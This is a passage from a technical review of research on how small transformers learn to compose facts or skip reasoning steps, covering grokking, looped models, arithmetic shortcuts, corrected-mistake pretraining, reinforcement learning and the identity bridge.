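With all four formats, the model still gave exposed people's birth cities and employers correctly about 95 percent of the time, but it named their friends correctly only 60 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent without added text. A friend is one of 100,000 people, many of whom share a first name, while there are far fewer possible cities and employers.

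### Composed or stored

Recall explains the good results for exposed people more simply than composition does. Karmim and colleagues kept the test people's questions out of fine-tuning, but they don't describe keeping those people's combined facts out of pretraining. So the model had probably already read that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford when they asked it where his friend was born.

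The amount of added text is consistent with this. The implicit sentences add about 70 million tokens to the training set, not counting repeated passes. That is about 87 tokens for each of the 800,000 two-hop facts in the exposed group, enough to state each fact several times.

If so, the model could answer by retrieving one stored triple, (Marcus Halloway, birthplace of friend, Ashford). This is the same kind of shortcut as linking the Olympic Games directly to Asia. The implicit triples have this form, and they worked better than the implicit sentences.

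Two other results also suggest that the model does not answer two-hop questions by composing single facts. With all four formats, it answered 76 percent of two-hop questions correctly by exact match but named the friend or enemy correctly only 60 percent of the time. If it had to identify that person first, we would expect it to do worse on two-hop questions than on naming the person. When Karmim and colleagues counted only cases where the model got both single facts right, it answered 60 percent of two-hop questions correctly with all four formats and 51 percent with implicit triples. A model that composes should do better when it knows both facts, but this model's overall scores were higher, at 76 and 71 percent. This comparison is rough because the scoring may differ between the two analyses.

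The model might still represent Delia Crane internally without being able to produce her name. Karmim and colleagues looked for her name at intermediate layers with the logit lens, which converts a layer's internal state into a prediction of the next token. Models trained on explicit sentences strongly predicted the friend's name but could not answer the two-hop question. Models trained on implicit triples did not predict the name but usually answered correctly. This again suggests that the models trained on implicit triples had stored the answer, although, as we will see, being able to read the bridge entity (here, the friend) from a model's layers is a poor sign of composition.

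An edit could help settle the question. If it replaced Delia as Marcus's friend with someone from another city, a model that relied on the stored triple would still answer "Ashford".

Karmim and colleagues suspect that the added text created "entity-specific associations rather than a reusable composition logic". Accuracy on three-hop questions, such as the birthday of a friend's enemy, supports this, since it never exceeded 0.15 for the exposed test people. Their clearest finding is therefore the negative result for held-out people. The positive result may show only that a model can learn shortcuts stated in its training text, in which case adding that text was the opposite of what Ju and colleagues recommend.

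### Composition after very long training

To rule out stored answers, researchers have to leave some combined facts out of training. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) did this in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, using abstract symbols instead of people. Their world had 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 facts, with 20 randomly chosen facts for each entity. They trained the model on every fact individually, but left 5 percent of the facts out of the two-hop training examples. They then tested the model on two-hop combinations it had never seen.

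Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, which fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point it could answer at most 9.2 percent of the unseen combinations, even when both facts had appeared in other combinations. As they kept training, accuracy on these combinations slowly rose and became almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

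To see what had changed, the researchers replaced individual internal states with states from a slightly different question and checked whether the answer changed. Early in training, the state that held the bridge entity had little effect on the answer, so the model was probably linking the whole question directly to a stored answer. Later, this state strongly affected the answer. The lower layers found the bridge entity, and the upper layers used it to find the second fact.

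The model thus learned the shortcut first and then replaced it, without any change to the text. Wang and colleagues explain this by the number of facts each method has to store. Suppose there are N single facts that appear in combinations, and φ combined facts in training for each of them:

memorising: N + φN facts

composing: at most 2N facts

Composing requires storing each single fact up to twice, once for each hop. One of Wang and colleagues' main experiments had 38,000 single facts (N) and 7.2 times as many two-hop facts (φ), so memorising meant storing about 312,000 facts and composing at most 76,000. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, should eventually favour the method that stores fewer facts. Wang and colleagues confirmed that stronger weight decay made grokking happen sooner.

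If this explanation is right, a higher φ should also speed up grokking, because it makes memorising less efficient. Grokking did happen faster at higher φ. With φ at 18, the model reached 96.7 percent accuracy on unseen combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities without changing φ did not speed up grokking.

This result complicates the argument from co-occurrence counts. Each added two-hop example puts the first and last items of a chain together, which Ju and colleagues would count as an opportunity for a shortcut, yet adding more of these examples made the model compose sooner. This may be because the examples cover many distinct chains, which are harder to memorise than many repetitions of one pair. A model can store the link between Twitter and the United States once, however often the two names appear together.

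Even after Wang and colleagues extended training to 2 million steps, the model still could not answer questions that combined two facts it had seen only individually. They think the model stored no second copy of those facts in its upper layers because the facts never served as a second hop in training.

### Why the second hop fails

Such questions don't show whether the first fact or the second causes the difficulty. To find out, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, also tested questions in which only one of the two facts had appeared in combinations during training. Their model first memorised the training examples, then learned to answer unseen combinations of facts that had each appeared in other combinations. Finally, it learned to use a fact that had not appeared in any combination as the first fact in a question, but never as the second.

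They then removed some facts from the second position in all two-hop training examples but still allowed them in the first. The model failed on questions that used these facts as the second hop, and its performance on other questions didn't change. Facts that appeared more often as second hops became usable in that role earlier in training.

A transformer reads from left to right, which explains why the first hop is easier. When the model has read only "Marcus Halloway's friend", its internal state is the same whether the question will end there or go on to ask about a birthplace. Training on the single fact therefore also trains the first hop. It doesn't train the second hop in the same way, because that hop starts from an internal representation of Delia Crane instead of her name in the text.

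Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found the same pattern in an eight-layer model trained in a similar world. When the model answered a question about a single fact, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only converted it into output. Blocking the upper layers' access to the entity's position in the text made little difference. Blocking the corresponding path in two-hop questions reduced accuracy almost to zero. Training on a single fact thus teaches the lower layers to look it up, but using that fact as a second hop requires the upper layers to look it up.

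This suggests a repair that does not change the training text. Zhang and colleagues built looped transformers, in which the lower and upper halves of the network share their weights. The table compares them with an ordinary GPT-style model. "Practised" means that the fact appeared in two-hop training examples.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model, symbols | Looped model, symbols | Looped model, Wikidata text |
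| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practised | Practised | near 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Not practised | Practised | over 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Practised | Not practised | near 0 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Not practised | Not practised | near 0 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

The last column shows results on natural-language questions based on Wikidata5M, a collection of facts about real entities. Zhang and colleagues do not report how an ordinary model did on these questions, so we can't tell how much looping helped. Looped models based on Llama did somewhat worse when neither fact was practised, scoring 0.54 on symbols and 0.62 on Wikidata text. Depth also mattered, and a looped model with four layers got only about 10 percent of the hardest symbolic questions right.

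Zhang and colleagues also tried to get the benefits of weight sharing without sharing weights, by feeding single facts into the upper four layers as additional training. The model then performed almost perfectly when only the second fact was unpractised, but its accuracy when only the first fact was unpractised fell from over 80 percent to about 6 percent. Training the two halves of the model separately on the single facts brought that accuracy back up to only 25 percent.

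These experiments narrow Karmim and colleagues' claim that exposure to combined text is necessary. It seems to be necessary for an ordinary transformer with ordinary training text, but Zhang and colleagues' looped models composed particular facts without having seen those facts combined. Venuto and Venuto found that an ordinary transformer composed facts after seeing each one in the position of a second hop, which suggests that the exposure need not be a true combination.

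These findings also suggest that prevention may need much less data than writing out every chain would. Developers would only have to make sure that each fact appears at least once as a second hop, and Wang and colleagues' world has 40,000 facts but about 800,000 two-hop chains. The corpus would still have to cover every fact, though, and obscure facts are the least likely to appear as a second hop by chance. Ye and colleagues found that even first-hop generalisation, which is easier, appeared when 80 percent of the facts were available for combined examples but not when 50 or 30 percent were.

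Results from Ye and colleagues give another reason for caution about tests that look for the bridge entity inside a model. They could read the right bridge entity from the internal state 92 percent of the time during the memorisation stage, before the model could compose anything. The model later came to represent the same entity in a similar way across different questions. In a variant of the experiment, bridge entities were briefly readable and then stopped being so, while two-hop accuracy kept rising. A model can therefore represent the bridge entity without using it, and the logit lens can miss a bridge entity that the model does use.

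### Comparisons and real facts

Wang and colleagues also trained models to compare two entities, for example by age. The models again generalised only after very long training, but this time they could also compare entities whose attributes had appeared only as single facts. Unlike in a chain of facts, neither lookup depends on the result of the other. The model can retrieve both ages in its lower layers and compare them in the upper ones, so it needs only one copy of each fact.

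This appears to conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models cannot compare facts without written steps. The two experiments differ in many ways, including how much practice the models had with comparisons. Wang and colleagues' models also did badly until long after they had fitted the training data, so a failure at the usual stopping point doesn't show that a transformer cannot learn the task.

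The contrast between comparison and composition also appears with real facts. In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) tried to produce grokking on real-world knowledge, which is difficult because real knowledge graphs are sparse. The number of two-hop chains per fact depends on how many further facts the graph contains about each bridge entity. In Wang and colleagues' world, every entity has 20 facts, so the ratio φ can approach 20. If each entity has only three facts on average, φ cannot go far above three unless someone adds data.

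Abramov and colleagues therefore generated additional facts to raise the ratio. On questions outside the training distribution, accuracy reached 96 percent for comparisons but only 7 percent for composition, up from 3 percent without the added data. Raising the ratio worked well for comparisons, which an ordinary transformer can already generalise to, but did very little for chains of facts that the model had not practised combining.

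### Natural text and larger models

Real training text differs from these invented worlds in ways that could help or harm composition. A news article might name a company, its chief executive and his nationality in successive sentences, and later refer to him only as "the company's boss". Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that appear together in long documents could substitute for their added sentences. They tested only two relations, friend and enemy, and used one mixture of biographies and combined text for each condition. Their results also come from single training runs, although the near-zero scores for held-out people are so consistent that chance is unlikely to explain them.

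Ye and colleagues argue that in real corpora, chains of facts are probably more common than isolated facts, and most entities appear in rich contexts. If so, the failure on unpractised facts might affect mainly obscure entities. But they present this as a plausible assumption and did not measure it, and Abramov and colleagues had to supplement sparse graphs, which suggests the opposite. Because a graph leaves out much of what ordinary text contains, neither source shows how often a typical fact serves as a second hop in a pretraining corpus.

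The amount of repetition is also unrealistic, since developers usually repeat most of their pretraining text only a few times. Karmim and colleagues' baseline models were trained on the same 60 million tokens about 650 times. At Wang and colleagues' batch size, the slow rise to near-perfect accuracy took more than a thousand passes through the training set. Large models are trained with far less repetition, so they may still rely on stored answers when training ends, unless the text contains enough distinct chains to make composition emerge early, as it did when φ was 18.

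Ye and colleagues repeated their main experiment with the architecture of Qwen2.5-1.5B (about 1.5 billion parameters). The model reached all three stages, but its accuracy with unpractised first facts fluctuated widely during training. Wang and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer steps but had the same limits. All these models are far smaller than the ones people use, and they learned only from invented facts. Some evidence suggests that practice on invented facts can carry over to real ones. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* found that reinforcement learning on fictional knowledge improved finished models' answers to real-world questions, but those models had already learned from ordinary text.

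## Small models trained from scratch on invented arithmetic problems

In the experiments with invented people, a model could avoid composing facts by memorizing the combined answer. A model can memorize far less in arithmetic, because the numbers and variable names are random and no pair of them has a fixed answer. If it still skips steps, it must have picked up a pattern in how the problems are built. Researchers can also vary the length, order and wording of the problems separately, and a program can check every step a model writes out.

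### Adding up the numbers

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on problems of one to five steps. The first step adds or subtracts two numbers, and each later step combines the previous result with a new number. All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning numbers wrap round to 0 after 22, so every number is a single token. The model had to answer without writing any steps. The researchers removed test problems that shared more than their first step with a training problem, so the model could not look up an intermediate result.

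When the lines always appeared in the order of calculation, the model solved every test problem of up to five steps. It also solved 99 percent of six-step problems and nearly 90 percent of seven-step problems, although its training data included none that long. Lin and colleagues then limited how far back each token could attend. When tokens could attend only to the current line, the model failed completely, but accuracy recovered quickly once they could also attend to the line before. This suggests that the model calculated one line at a time and passed each result to the next.

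They then trained a model on problems with shuffled lines, and it solved only about 40 percent of five-step problems. It seems to have relied on chaining the numbers, the shortcut that ignores the order of subtraction. For example:

a = 9 + 5, b = a − 4, c = 12 − b. What is c?

The right answer is 12 − 10 = 2, but the shortcut gives 9 + 5 − 4 − 12 = −2, which is 21 modulo 23. The order of the lines doesn't affect the shortcut's sum, so a model using it never has to work out which line depends on which.

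If the model does this, it should fail when a line subtracts a variable from a number. The table shows accuracy on five-step problems with shuffled lines. A template is a sequence of calculations that can appear with different variable names. The first model started from random weights, and the others started from GPT-2 Medium, a larger model pretrained on ordinary text.

| Starting point and number of five-step templates | No variable subtracted (%) | One (%) | Two (%) | Three (%) | Four (%) |
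| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights, 25,000 | 90 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-2 Medium, 25,000 | 100 | 90 | 83 | 35 | 8 |
| GPT-2 Medium, 50,000 | 100 | 97 | 92 | 70 | 26 |
| GPT-2 Medium, 500,000 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 81 | 44 |

A random guess would be right about 4 percent of the time, so the first model learned almost nothing about problems with two or more subtracted variables. The model trained on ordered lines did nearly as well with subtracted variables as without them, even on seven-step problems. Lin and colleagues also replaced internal states in one of the models that started from GPT-2 Medium. The state at a variable's position affected the answer when the variable was subtracted. In the other kinds of line, only the numbers and the final position mattered, as we would expect if the model was adding the numbers directly.

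Varied biographies helped Allen-Zhu and Li's model retrieve facts, but varying the order of the lines in these arithmetic problems made the model worse. One explanation is that shuffling removed a helpful cue instead of unreliable ones, since in ordered problems the variable always refers to the line above. Shuffling did not remove the shortcut, because numbers can be added in any order. The model trained on ordered lines had therefore not learned to track variables either, and its method worked only while the lines stayed in order.

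The training data contained plenty of evidence against the shortcut. About a quarter of the later steps subtracted a variable, so adding up the numbers gives the right answer to about 56 percent of three-step problems but only 32 percent of five-step problems. However, only about one in 256 five-step problems subtracted a variable at all four later steps. Lin and colleagues do not describe raising that share, which would have been the most direct way to make the shortcut less useful.

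Lin and colleagues expanded the dataset from 850,000 to 7.6 million problems by including every possible line order of every template, instead of at most five, but the model overfitted quickly. Adding more distinct calculations worked better. Increasing the number of five-step templates from 25,000 to 500,000 raised accuracy from 35 to 81 percent when three variables were subtracted. Lin and colleagues call the benefit of more data slight and conclude that it does not fix the underlying flaw. That seems too pessimistic for problems of the lengths the model trained on, though even the best model failed on more than half of the hardest ones. The gain from more distinct calculations fits Wang and colleagues' finding that more distinct chains of facts made composition emerge sooner.

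GPT-4o, a model from 2024, has the same weakness as the models trained on invented problems. When it had to answer directly, it solved nearly all three-step problems with no subtracted variables, but only about 30 percent of those with two. It did better than that even on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables.

### Training on mistakes and their corrections

Models can also skip steps when they write out their solutions. *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on corrected mistakes helps. Its invented school-style problems have solutions that define one quantity after another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom. The models' most common mistake was to start defining a quantity before working out everything it depends on.

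*Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1* (2024), which introduced the problems, found that many of these mistakes come from errors in the model's internal state, not from chance in sampling. The state wrongly marks a quantity as necessary or ready to compute. Once the model has written the quantity's name, its state often changes to show that the quantity isn't ready. Ye, Xu and colleagues trained a detector to read this signal and had the model go back and try again whenever it found a mistake. The detector was 99 percent accurate, but this raised accuracy on problems with 23 operations only from 78 to 80 percent.

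They had more success when they changed the pretraining text. At the start of some solution sentences, they inserted a quantity that could not yet be computed, followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the correct step. They kept the total number of tokens the same, so the model trained on fewer problems. The table compares this method with others on problems with 23 operations, although the training problems had at most 15.

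| Training | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Pretraining on error-free solutions | 78 |
| Pretraining with corrected mistakes, 20 percent rate | 92 |
| Pretraining with corrected mistakes, 50 percent rate | 94 |
| Error-free pretraining, then LoRA on corrected mistakes | 63 to 79 |
| Error-free pretraining, then full fine-tuning on corrected mistakes | 88 |

Training on mistakes did not make the model error-prone. When trained at the 20 percent mistake rate, it went back to correct a mistake fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

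LoRA fine-tuning added almost nothing and sometimes made the model worse. It used about as many steps and examples as pretraining, so the training wasn't too short. When the researchers updated all the weights instead, the model learned to correct errors. Averaged over all tests, full fine-tuning reached 96.9 percent, compared with 96.2 percent for pretraining on corrected mistakes from the start and 91.8 percent for error-free pretraining. But full fine-tuning used as many tokens as the original pretraining, so the model trained for twice as long in total.

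Ye, Xu and colleagues conclude that corrections belong in pretraining. Their results support this on grounds of efficiency, since a developer who adds corrections later may have to repeat much of the training. The results don't show that the model has to learn the skill early. When pretraining was doubled in length, a model trained on corrected mistakes throughout did about as well as one trained on them only in the second half. This matters for Karmim and colleagues' results, where LoRA barely improved two-hop accuracy. The reason may be that LoRA changes so few weights, so the result does not by itself show that later training is too late.

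Corrected mistakes can be easy to produce. Ye, Xu and colleagues also made fake mistakes by inserting a quantity from a later sentence of the same solution, which requires no understanding of the problem. Some of these weren't mistakes, because the quantity could already be computed. Even so, accuracy on problems with 23 operations rose to 91 percent at the 20 percent rate, nearly as high as with real mistakes. At the 50 percent rate, it fell to 61 percent, well below that of the model trained without mistakes.

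### Varying three training stages separately

For their three-stage experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of invented word problems. A program builds each problem from a dependency graph, in which every quantity is a node and arrows show which other quantities it depends on. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. The program can turn the same graph into a story about animals in zoos, teachers and schools, or film festivals.

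One problem is about schools in three invented cities. Westhaven has 3 public high schools, the same number of elementary schools, and 2 medical schools. Brightford has as many medical schools as Westhaven has schools in total, and Evervale has twice as many medical schools as Brightford. Evervale has 22 schools in total. Its number of elementary schools equals its number of public high schools plus the number of medical schools in Westhaven. How many public high schools does Evervale have?

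Westhaven has 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 schools, so Brightford has 8 medical schools and Evervale has 16. If Evervale has x public high schools, then x + (x + 2) + 16 = 22, so x = 2. The problem doesn't include the rule that a city's total is the sum of its schools of each type, so the model has to supply that step. The full version also includes numbers for Brightford that the solution doesn't need.

The models wrote out their solutions, and a program converted each one back into a graph to compare it with the correct graph:

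step accuracy = (1/|V|) × Σ s(v), summed over all v in V

V is the set of quantities in the correct solution. The score s(v) is 1 if the model calculates quantity v from the right quantities and gets the right value, and 0 otherwise. A solution counts as correct only if every quantity in V scores 1, giving a step accuracy of 1, and the final answer is right. A solution that guesses the answer or leaves out a step is therefore marked wrong, but extra steps are allowed.

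Zhang and colleagues measured success with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. If only pass@1 rises, the model has become more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. A rise in pass@128 is better evidence of new ability.

### Problems just out of reach

In the first experiment, a model pretrained on problems with 2 to 10 operations could solve nearly all problems of that length within 128 attempts, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on about 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges. The method, GRPO, generates several solutions to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

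On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, regardless of how long the training problems were. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations also raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42 percentage points, including on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the model had not trained on. But when the training problems had 17 to 20 operations, the reward barely rose, probably because the model produced too few correct solutions to learn from.

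This may explain why researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only makes existing ability more reliable. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), for example, found that new ability was rare in released models, but their pretraining may already cover most of the tested material. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) also found that difficulty matters. It proved that a one-layer transformer rewarded only for its final answer learns to follow a chain step by step if enough of the training problems are short. Short problems help because the model sometimes solves them before it has learned the method.

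The gain from reinforcement learning also depends on the pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of harder problems (7 to 10 operations) in pretraining, then always used problems with 11 to 14 operations for reinforcement learning. The gain was largest, over 22 points of pass@128 on the longest problems, when the 7-to-10-operation problems made up 20 percent of the pretraining data. With a larger share of them, reinforcement learning added less, but the final model was better. A large gain from later training can therefore be a sign that pretraining left out something useful.

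### Exposure to a new setting

To test how much exposure to a new setting a model needs, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models mainly on zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations and added a small share of school problems, all with two operations. The models then practised equally on zoo and school problems of every length. They learned to solve longer school problems, even those with 20 operations, when school problems made up 1 percent of the pretraining data, but not when the share was 0.1 percent or zero. With 1 percent, pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

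What the examples contain can matter more than how many there are, so the 1 percent figure isn't a general threshold. In another experiment, school problems again made up only 0.1 percent of the pretraining text, but they covered the full range of 2 to 20 operations. The model then improved substantially on school problems even when it practised only on zoo problems. It's also unclear whether the share or the absolute amount matters, because the corpus was always 10 billion tokens. One percent of that is 100 million tokens, which would be less than a thousandth of a percent of a 15-trillion-token corpus. If the share matters, a corpus has room for at most a hundred settings at 1 percent each.

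Reinforcement learning needs enough variety in its practice problems too. In models pretrained on data containing 1 percent two-operation school problems, it barely improved performance on school problems when they made up 1 percent or less of the practice. At about 10 percent, pass@128 improved by more than 76 points, and larger shares added little. Practising only on school problems did not harm performance on zoo problems.

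### Mid-training and rewards for correct steps

Developers can also teach the harder problems by showing the model worked solutions. Zhang and colleagues did this in mid-training, mostly with problems of 11 to 14 operations. To compare its cost with that of reinforcement learning, they converted both into training tokens:

T ≈ (5/3) × N × r × L

N is the number of practice problems, r is the number of solutions the model generates for each one, and L is the length allowed for a problem and its solution. With r = 6 and L = 2,048, each practice problem takes as much compute as 20,480 tokens of mid-training.

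On the hardest problems, a combination of mid-training and reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 percentage points with the same compute. But with budgets of 8.4 billion tokens or more, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on those problems. Pass@1 was highest on problems with 11 to 14 operations when most of the budget went to mid-training, and on problems with 15 to 20 operations when most of it went to reinforcement learning.

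To reduce reward hacking, Zhang and colleagues also added the step accuracy to the reward, so that a right answer reached through wrong steps earned less:

reward = α × answer score + (1 − α) × step accuracy

They also tried a stricter rule that rewarded a correct answer only if every step was correct. Including the steps in the reward raised pass@1 by 4 to 5 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations and reduced structural errors, such as missing steps. Of the weighted mixtures, α = 0.2 gave the best balance, and the strict rule improved results further. These gains are partly expected, because the test also required every step to be correct. The method also needs a correct graph to compare with, which doesn't exist for most real questions. It can't help a model that answers without writing steps, as Lin and colleagues' models did.

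Reinforcement learning can discourage invalid steps even when the reward does not check for them. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small transformer on rules that replace strings of letters with single letters, such as dff → b. The model then had to reduce a longer string to a given letter. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time would exceed the length limit, so the model needed shortcuts. Some shortcuts are valid, such as replacing bae with a, which combines ae → c and bc → a. Others break the rules but can still end at the right letter, and the reward did not penalise them.

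The researchers compared reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate its own successful solutions. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then stalled, and many of its shortcuts were invalid. Reinforcement learning produced few invalid shortcuts and many more valid ones. The model trained this way solved problems in the two hardest groups within 16 attempts, whereas the pretrained model had solved none of those it was tested on in 1,024 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues' explanation is that rejection fine-tuning copies every step of a successful solution, including any invalid ones. Reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts at the same problem, so a step that is more common in failures than in successes becomes less likely.

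### What has to come before reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that both pretraining data and later training matter in dealing with shortcuts. In their experiments, pretraining had to supply the parts, and later training could combine them in longer solutions and reduce invalid steps. The models learned to solve problems with 15 to 20 operations after seeing only shorter ones, so pretraining did not have to contain every combination. But later training could not repair every gap, because reinforcement learning failed to teach the models to solve school problems when pretraining had included none.

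Pretraining text sometimes has to show steps following each other, and not only the steps themselves. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often one letter replacement followed another in their model's pretraining data. Models trained on longer runs of replacements later developed more valid shortcuts. A control model trained on just as many replacements, but fewer in a row, did about as badly as a model trained on fewer replacements overall.

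In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested whether three existing models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters could combine two operations they had learned separately. One operation moved the first digit of a five-digit number to the end, and the other added 3 to the first digit. After supervised training, the models could do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 combined test problems, even with 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning then failed to improve two of the models. The third, Gemma-3-1B, rose to 48 percent at pass@1, apparently because it had already solved 6 of 2,000 practice problems by chance. When Qu first trained the models on 100 combined examples, reinforcement learning improved all three. With 300 examples, their final pass@1 scores were between 87 and 99 percent.

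Other experiments suggest that a model must succeed occasionally before reinforcement learning can help. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning taught models to solve problems with three to five parts only if the earlier supervised training had included two-part problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practising skills separately was not enough for models to learn to combine them. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), reinforcement learning replaced a habit from earlier training only after about 35 groups of attempts had each included a success. This could make shortcuts hard to remove, because a model that nearly always takes the shortcut rarely uses the proper method, so training can rarely reward it.

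In Qu's experiments and in *Select and Improve*, the combined examples came from supervised training before reinforcement learning, so they did not have to be in the pretraining data. Qu needed only a few hundred, which is much less work than rewriting a corpus. But Qu's two operations work the same way on any number, so a few hundred examples can teach a model to chain them, whereas in Karmim and colleagues' experiments, combined facts about some people did not help models answer questions about others.

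## Mathematical results on shortcuts and composition

### Why training favours a stored answer

Suppose a training sentence states that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford, and the model has 100 cities to choose from. The next-token loss on the city's name is

loss = −ln P(Ashford)

This is 4.6 if the model gives every city the same probability, and 0.7 if it gives Ashford a probability of one half.

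A direct link from "Marcus Halloway", "friend" and "born" to "Ashford" lowers the loss as soon as it begins to form. Composition lowers the loss only when early layers produce Delia Crane and later layers use that to get to Ashford. Until the later layers can do this, the direct link is the quickest way to lower the loss.

Zhang and colleagues, who built the looped models in the experiments with abstract symbols, tested when a model stops relying on such links. They took the internal state for a bridge entity from one fact and put it into a two-hop question that reached the same entity through another fact. This is like replacing "Delia, as Marcus's friend" with "Delia, as someone else's enemy". A model that composes should still answer correctly, because Delia's birthplace is the same either way. Early in training, the model usually answered incorrectly after the swap. It began to answer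 correctly after the swap at about the time it started to answer combinations it had never seen.

### Where a single fact ends up

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" to explain why combining two facts is difficult. Shallow layers identify the performer as John Lennon, and deeper layers must then retrieve the fact that his spouse is Yoko Ono. They can't do this if only the shallow layers store that fact.

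In the experiments with abstract symbols, training on single facts mainly taught the shallow layers to look them up, while the deeper layers only converted the result into output. Zhang and colleagues checked this by using a single linear formula to predict the final state of their eight-layer network from its state at layer 5. The predictions were almost perfect for single facts but clearly worse for two-hop questions, where the deeper layers still had to combine the bridge entity with the second relation.

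This account may not extend to longer chains. *Layer-Order Inversion* recorded the earliest layer at which each entity became readable in questions that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. In Llama 3, the bridge entity in two-hop questions appeared at about layer 5 on average and the answer at about layer 10. In four-hop questions, the answer appeared at about layer 4, before the first bridge entity. The paper proposes that shallow layers recall many related facts at once and deeper layers select among them. But a stored link from the subject to the answer would produce the same pattern, and the questions come from MQuAKE, the benchmark in which Ju and colleagues found many co-occurring pairs. The early answers are therefore weak evidence against the layer-location account, which the experiments with invented facts support for two hops.

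### The identity bridge

A bridge entity has two roles. "Delia Crane" is an output when the model names Marcus's friend, and an input when someone asks where she was born. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, point out that nothing in the two single facts requires the network to treat these as the same person. They therefore added a trivial kind of example, the identity bridge, in which the model reads a bridge entity's name and has to repeat it. The training data for one chain are then:

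- (Marcus, friend) → Delia
- (Delia, birthplace) → Ashford
- Delia → Delia

The test is (Marcus, friend, birthplace), and the training data contain no combined facts about anyone.

Lin, Chen and Xu first analysed a one-layer model that gives each input word a row of scores, one for every possible answer, and adds the rows together. A simplified version with three entities shows why the third example matters. We can ignore the relation words, which mainly determine whether the answer is a person or a city, and treat each score as a lead over rival names:

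| Input | Score for Delia | Score for Ashford |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marcus | 1 | x |
| Delia | y | 1 |

The two single facts require the scores of 1. The model answers the two-hop question correctly if x is also positive, but no training example sets x directly. Gradient descent on this kind of model tends towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that is low when rows share a pattern. For a two-by-two table, the square of this norm is the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant:

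size² = 2 + x² + y² + 2|1 − xy|

Without the identity bridge, x = y = 0 gives 4, and so does x = y = 1. Training has no reason to connect Marcus to Ashford. The identity bridge requires y to be at least 1, and with y = 1 the formula becomes

size² = 3 + x² + 2|1 − x|

This quantity is 5 when x = 0 and falls to its minimum of 4 when x = 1. The solution that fits the training examples and minimizes this quantity now includes a link from Marcus to Ashford, although no example contains both names.

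Lin, Chen and Xu proved the general version for a large number of chains with one relation for each hop. The one-layer model answers every unseen two-hop question correctly with identity examples and none without them.

However, the model has learned a direct link from Marcus to Ashford, which Lin, Chen and Xu call a shortcut. The identity bridge therefore lets this model answer new questions correctly without taking both steps.

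The weakness shows when Marcus also has an enemy, because his row then has to favour both the friend's birthplace and the enemy's. The word "friend" adds the same scores whoever the question is about, so it cannot reliably pick out the right city. Lin, Chen and Xu found a similar weakness in 12-layer models built like Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma. Accuracy on unseen two-hop questions was nearly perfect with one possible first relation, but fell steadily as they increased the number to nine. GPT-2's accuracy fell in much the same way as the one-layer model's. Stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights recovered much of the loss. These changes also brought the internal state after "Marcus's friend" closer to the state for "Delia", which looks more like composition.

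### A proof by resemblance

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, reached a similar result by treating two-hop reasoning as a kind of analogy. If two things share one property, a model may transfer another property between them. For example, if a model learns that chairs and sofas are both for resting and that sofas are furniture, it may conclude that chairs are furniture. Marcus and Delia share a property when the training data contain both "Marcus → Delia" and "Delia → Delia". The model then gives them similar internal representations and applies what it learns about Delia to Marcus as well.

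Xu and colleagues proved two theorems about a simplified block with an attention layer and a linear layer, trained one after the other. With identity examples, training reaches a point where the model fits its data and makes no errors on the two-hop test. Without them, the model still fits its data, but its error rate on the test is 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of chains, which is no better than guessing. When they trained a full GPT-2 on the same kind of data, it scored 99.7 percent with identity examples and 0 percent without. The similarity between the two ends of the first hop, on a scale where 1 means identical direction, was 0.96 with identity examples and 0.02 without.

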